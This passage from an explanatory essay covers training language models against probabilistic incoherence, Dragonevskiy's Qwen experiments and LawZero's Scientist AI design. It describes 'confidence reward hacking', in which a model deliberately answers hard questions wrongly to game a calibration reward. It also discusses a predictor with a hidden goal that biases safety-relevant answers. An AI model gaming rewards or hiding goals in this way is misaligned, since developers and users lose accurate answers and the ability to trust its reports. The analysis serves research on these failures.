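Training can improve coherence without any bets. In 2023, Betz and Richardson made their small models of an artificial language more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from text it has generated. As Andrews recounts, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasting questions. The model then did better on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, although the training hadn't targeted consistency.

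Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, trained against Dutch books directly. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, penalises a model by how much a bettor could be sure to win by betting against its answers to four types of related question. They compared it with fine-tuning on the Brier score, which requires knowing the correct answers. The Dutch book penalty produced more coherent probabilities, both on questions like those in training and on different ones.

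The paper concludes that training against coherence violations works better than fitting data on correctness alone. This is true for coherence, which only the first method trained for directly, but it doesn't show which method gives more accurate probabilities. The result on questions different from those used in training is more informative, because a model that had only memorised how to answer its training questions would have done badly on them.

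### Coherent forecasts with no information

A model can also avoid the penalty without learning anything. It can give all the answers equal probabilities, or give one answer a probability of 1 regardless of the evidence, since both forecasts are coherent.

Training against incoherence changes weights that affect the model's answers to every question, and the easiest change may be one that makes all the answers alike. The dominance theorem doesn't rule this out, because training doesn't move each forecast to the nearest coherent one.

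Dragonevskiy tested whether this happens in practice by training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Every run rewarded correct answers to factual questions. Some also penalised the profit that the best possible bettor could make on two kinds of pair: a statement and its negation, and the same statement presented in a Russian and an English format.

In the first experiment, the penalty reduced the typical sure loss on negations from 0.331 with factual training alone to 0.003. But two of the four runs fell to chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two ways a model could collapse. Either all its probabilities moved to 0.5, or they became extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth.

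Answering 0.5 to everything avoided incoherence because all the bets were on pairs. On a partition of three answers, those probabilities would sum to 1.5, so adding larger partitions would rule out this strategy. A model could still assign 1/3 to each answer, or be certain of an arbitrary one, and remain coherent.

### Adding a reward for accuracy

In the runs that collapsed, Dragonevskiy had rewarded the model for accuracy, but not on the statements used in the bets. In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on those statements wherever the truth was known. The penalty did not apply to statements about fictional people and places, since a probability near 0.5 is reasonable for them. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight on the bettor's profit and kept the version of the model from each run that scored best on separate questions.

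| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Sure loss, negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Sure loss, two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

The third column comes from the first experiment. With the Brier penalty, eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one narrowly missed it and one clearly got worse. The trained models were far more coherent than those trained on facts alone and about as accurate.

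Another ten runs used the Brier penalty without the bettor. The sure loss on negations fell to 0.118, since a model that learns the truth of both a statement and its negation also learns that they have opposite truth values. The sure loss between formats was 0.137, no better than with factual training alone. This supports the finding of Matta and colleagues that rewarding accuracy doesn't by itself produce coherence, and it shows that the bettor is needed most for coherence between formats.

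Training is sensitive to how the penalties are weighted. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 51.3% accuracy on new facts, about the same as guessing. Halving the weight on the bettor's profit or raising the weight on the Brier score prevented this collapse in all four further runs, but four runs are too few to show that either change is reliable.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed rewards for both accuracy and calibration reduced accuracy, mainly on harder questions. It calls this confidence reward hacking.

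Suppose a model earns 0.5 points for a correct answer and loses the squared error of its confidence. On a hard question where it has a 30% chance of being right, its best honest attempt has a confidence of 0.3 and an expected reward of 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06. The model does better by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. If a correct answer earns a full point, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09, and the incentive to answer wrongly disappears.

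This kind of gaming is possible only when the model chooses the answer that the developer grades. In a test on a fixed partition, a model asked about a rise in interest rates can't switch to an easier event. Developers who train on free-form answers need to check that accuracy hasn't fallen on the hardest questions, because an average over all questions can hide such a drop.

### Testing on new kinds of event

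A model may learn to satisfy the rules only on the kinds of question it was trained on. Dragonevskiy therefore tested kinds that the training bets had not covered, including transitivity (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C). The average sure loss on these sets of three statements was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 after training with the bettor and the Brier penalty. Training on facts alone had made the model less coherent here. With the bettor, it became more coherent than it had been before training, even though the bettor had never bet on sets of three statements.

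The benefit didn't extend to every rule. In the first experiment, the sure loss on "A and B" questions was 0.070 before any training and 0.069 after training with the bettor. Results on transitivity questions did improve, possibly because those questions used relations that the model had practised in pairs.

Changes in wording caused a smaller problem. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, and then tested it with a new phrase for negation. With the new phrase, the typical sure loss was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. With the phrase used in training, it was below 0.00001, so part of what the model learned was specific to that phrase.

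Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of which statements are related. To test whether a program could find the relations, Dragonevskiy replaced the perfect bettor with a small network that divided its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features such as shared words. Training raised the share of its stake on genuine bets from about 50% to 75%, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as it had with the perfect bettor. The questions still came from templates, so this is only a step towards training on free text.

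### LawZero's Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies which coherent distribution a model should learn. In its Scientist AI design, a component called the Predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. The Predictor's training objective must be zero when its forecast is the Bayesian posterior and positive for any other forecast. The posterior results from taking a broad set of initial probabilities for possible theories of the world and updating them on a fixed body of data. Equal probabilities or arbitrary certainties are coherent, but they minimise this objective only if the data support them.

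Training encourages consistency through explanations. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for an observation, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. In the textile-plant example, the parts implied a 0.307 chance that the plant would close. If the Predictor gave 0.1 while keeping the same probabilities for the parts, the conflict would add to its training loss. To avoid that added loss while giving a false answer, it would have to change the parts as well. But the probability that the newspaper is careful also affects how well the Predictor explains the newspaper's other reports, so a false value there would reduce accuracy elsewhere.

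Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and not strategic, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken. Their argument that the design should produce one has four main steps:

1. The training data distinguish facts from claims. A website's statement that the Earth is flat enters the data as "this website stated that the Earth is flat", which is true.
2. For every such claim, the Explainer must consider whether the claim itself is true. One fact can explain many people's statements, so the best explanations should refer to facts and not only to what people tend to write.
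3. The posterior depends only on the initial probabilities and the data. It contains no separate policy about what to tell anyone.
4. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so influencing events can't improve its training score.

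These steps describe the ideal endpoint, which a real Predictor won't reach. Bengio and colleagues add that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of related actions. They prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training increased the share at most a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both quantities should be small but don't measure them.

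The argument is more convincing against accidental dishonesty than against errors in the target. Bengio and colleagues specify the objective by where its minimum lies rather than by a formula that a developer could compute. The exact posterior is far too complex to calculate. They also concede that a network might contain knowledge it can't express in words, which the Explainer would never reveal. A network with a hidden goal could then produce coherent explanations and still bias the answers that matter for safety, though Bengio and colleagues expect such a bias to raise the training loss.

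The consistency penalty has a narrower role in this design than in Andrews's proposal. It penalizes an isolated lie, but the design relies on the data to rule out a false story that is consistent. Training pushes less strongly towards the truth on questions the data can't settle, such as what someone secretly intended. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as still under construction, so these are arguments about a design rather than results from a trained model.

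### Whether incoherence still reveals errors

Before a model is trained against incoherence, its incoherence can indicate what it doesn't know. Dragonevskiy found that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, its typical sure loss was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair. A user without an answer key could have used this to decide which of the model's answers to doubt.

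Training against the sure loss may hide an error without correcting it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3, and a model gives 0.5 when asked directly but 0.3 when it combines its probabilities for the event's parts. Training can make both answers 0.3, both 0.4 or both 0.5. All three outcomes close the gap, but only the first corrects the error. In the other two, a reviewer who uses large gaps to find doubtful answers, as Potash's results support, could no longer find the error that way.

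This happened in Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs, which had almost no sure loss on negations but did no better than chance on chains of comparisons. None of the works cited here measured the correlation between incoherence and error before and after such training, so it is unknown how well incoherence still predicts error in the successful runs.

Low incoherence can be uninformative even if nobody trained the model to be coherent. Within a single question format, the 7-billion-parameter model had a median sure loss of 0.0001, but nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. SmolLM3, a model from another family, was confident about real facts and much less sure about invented ones, as a user would want. A developer should therefore check both a model's sure loss and its confidence on questions it can't answer.

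Developers could also keep some rules and kinds of event out of training and use them only for tests. This works less well when the training generalises better. The improvement on transitivity is good for coherence, but it also means a test of transitivity may no longer be independent of the training. Developers would need some questions with known answers to find out whether the remaining gaps still indicate errors.

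Corrections avoid this problem if the developer saves the original numbers. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, a high total confidence over the rival answers is a warning sign, since the total tends to be higher when the model is wrong. Dividing by the total makes the final probabilities more coherent, and the developer can still log the total for a reviewer. After training, the closest substitute is a saved copy of the earlier model. Reviewers can use it to find where that model was confused, but not to find new errors that the trained model has learned to make consistently.
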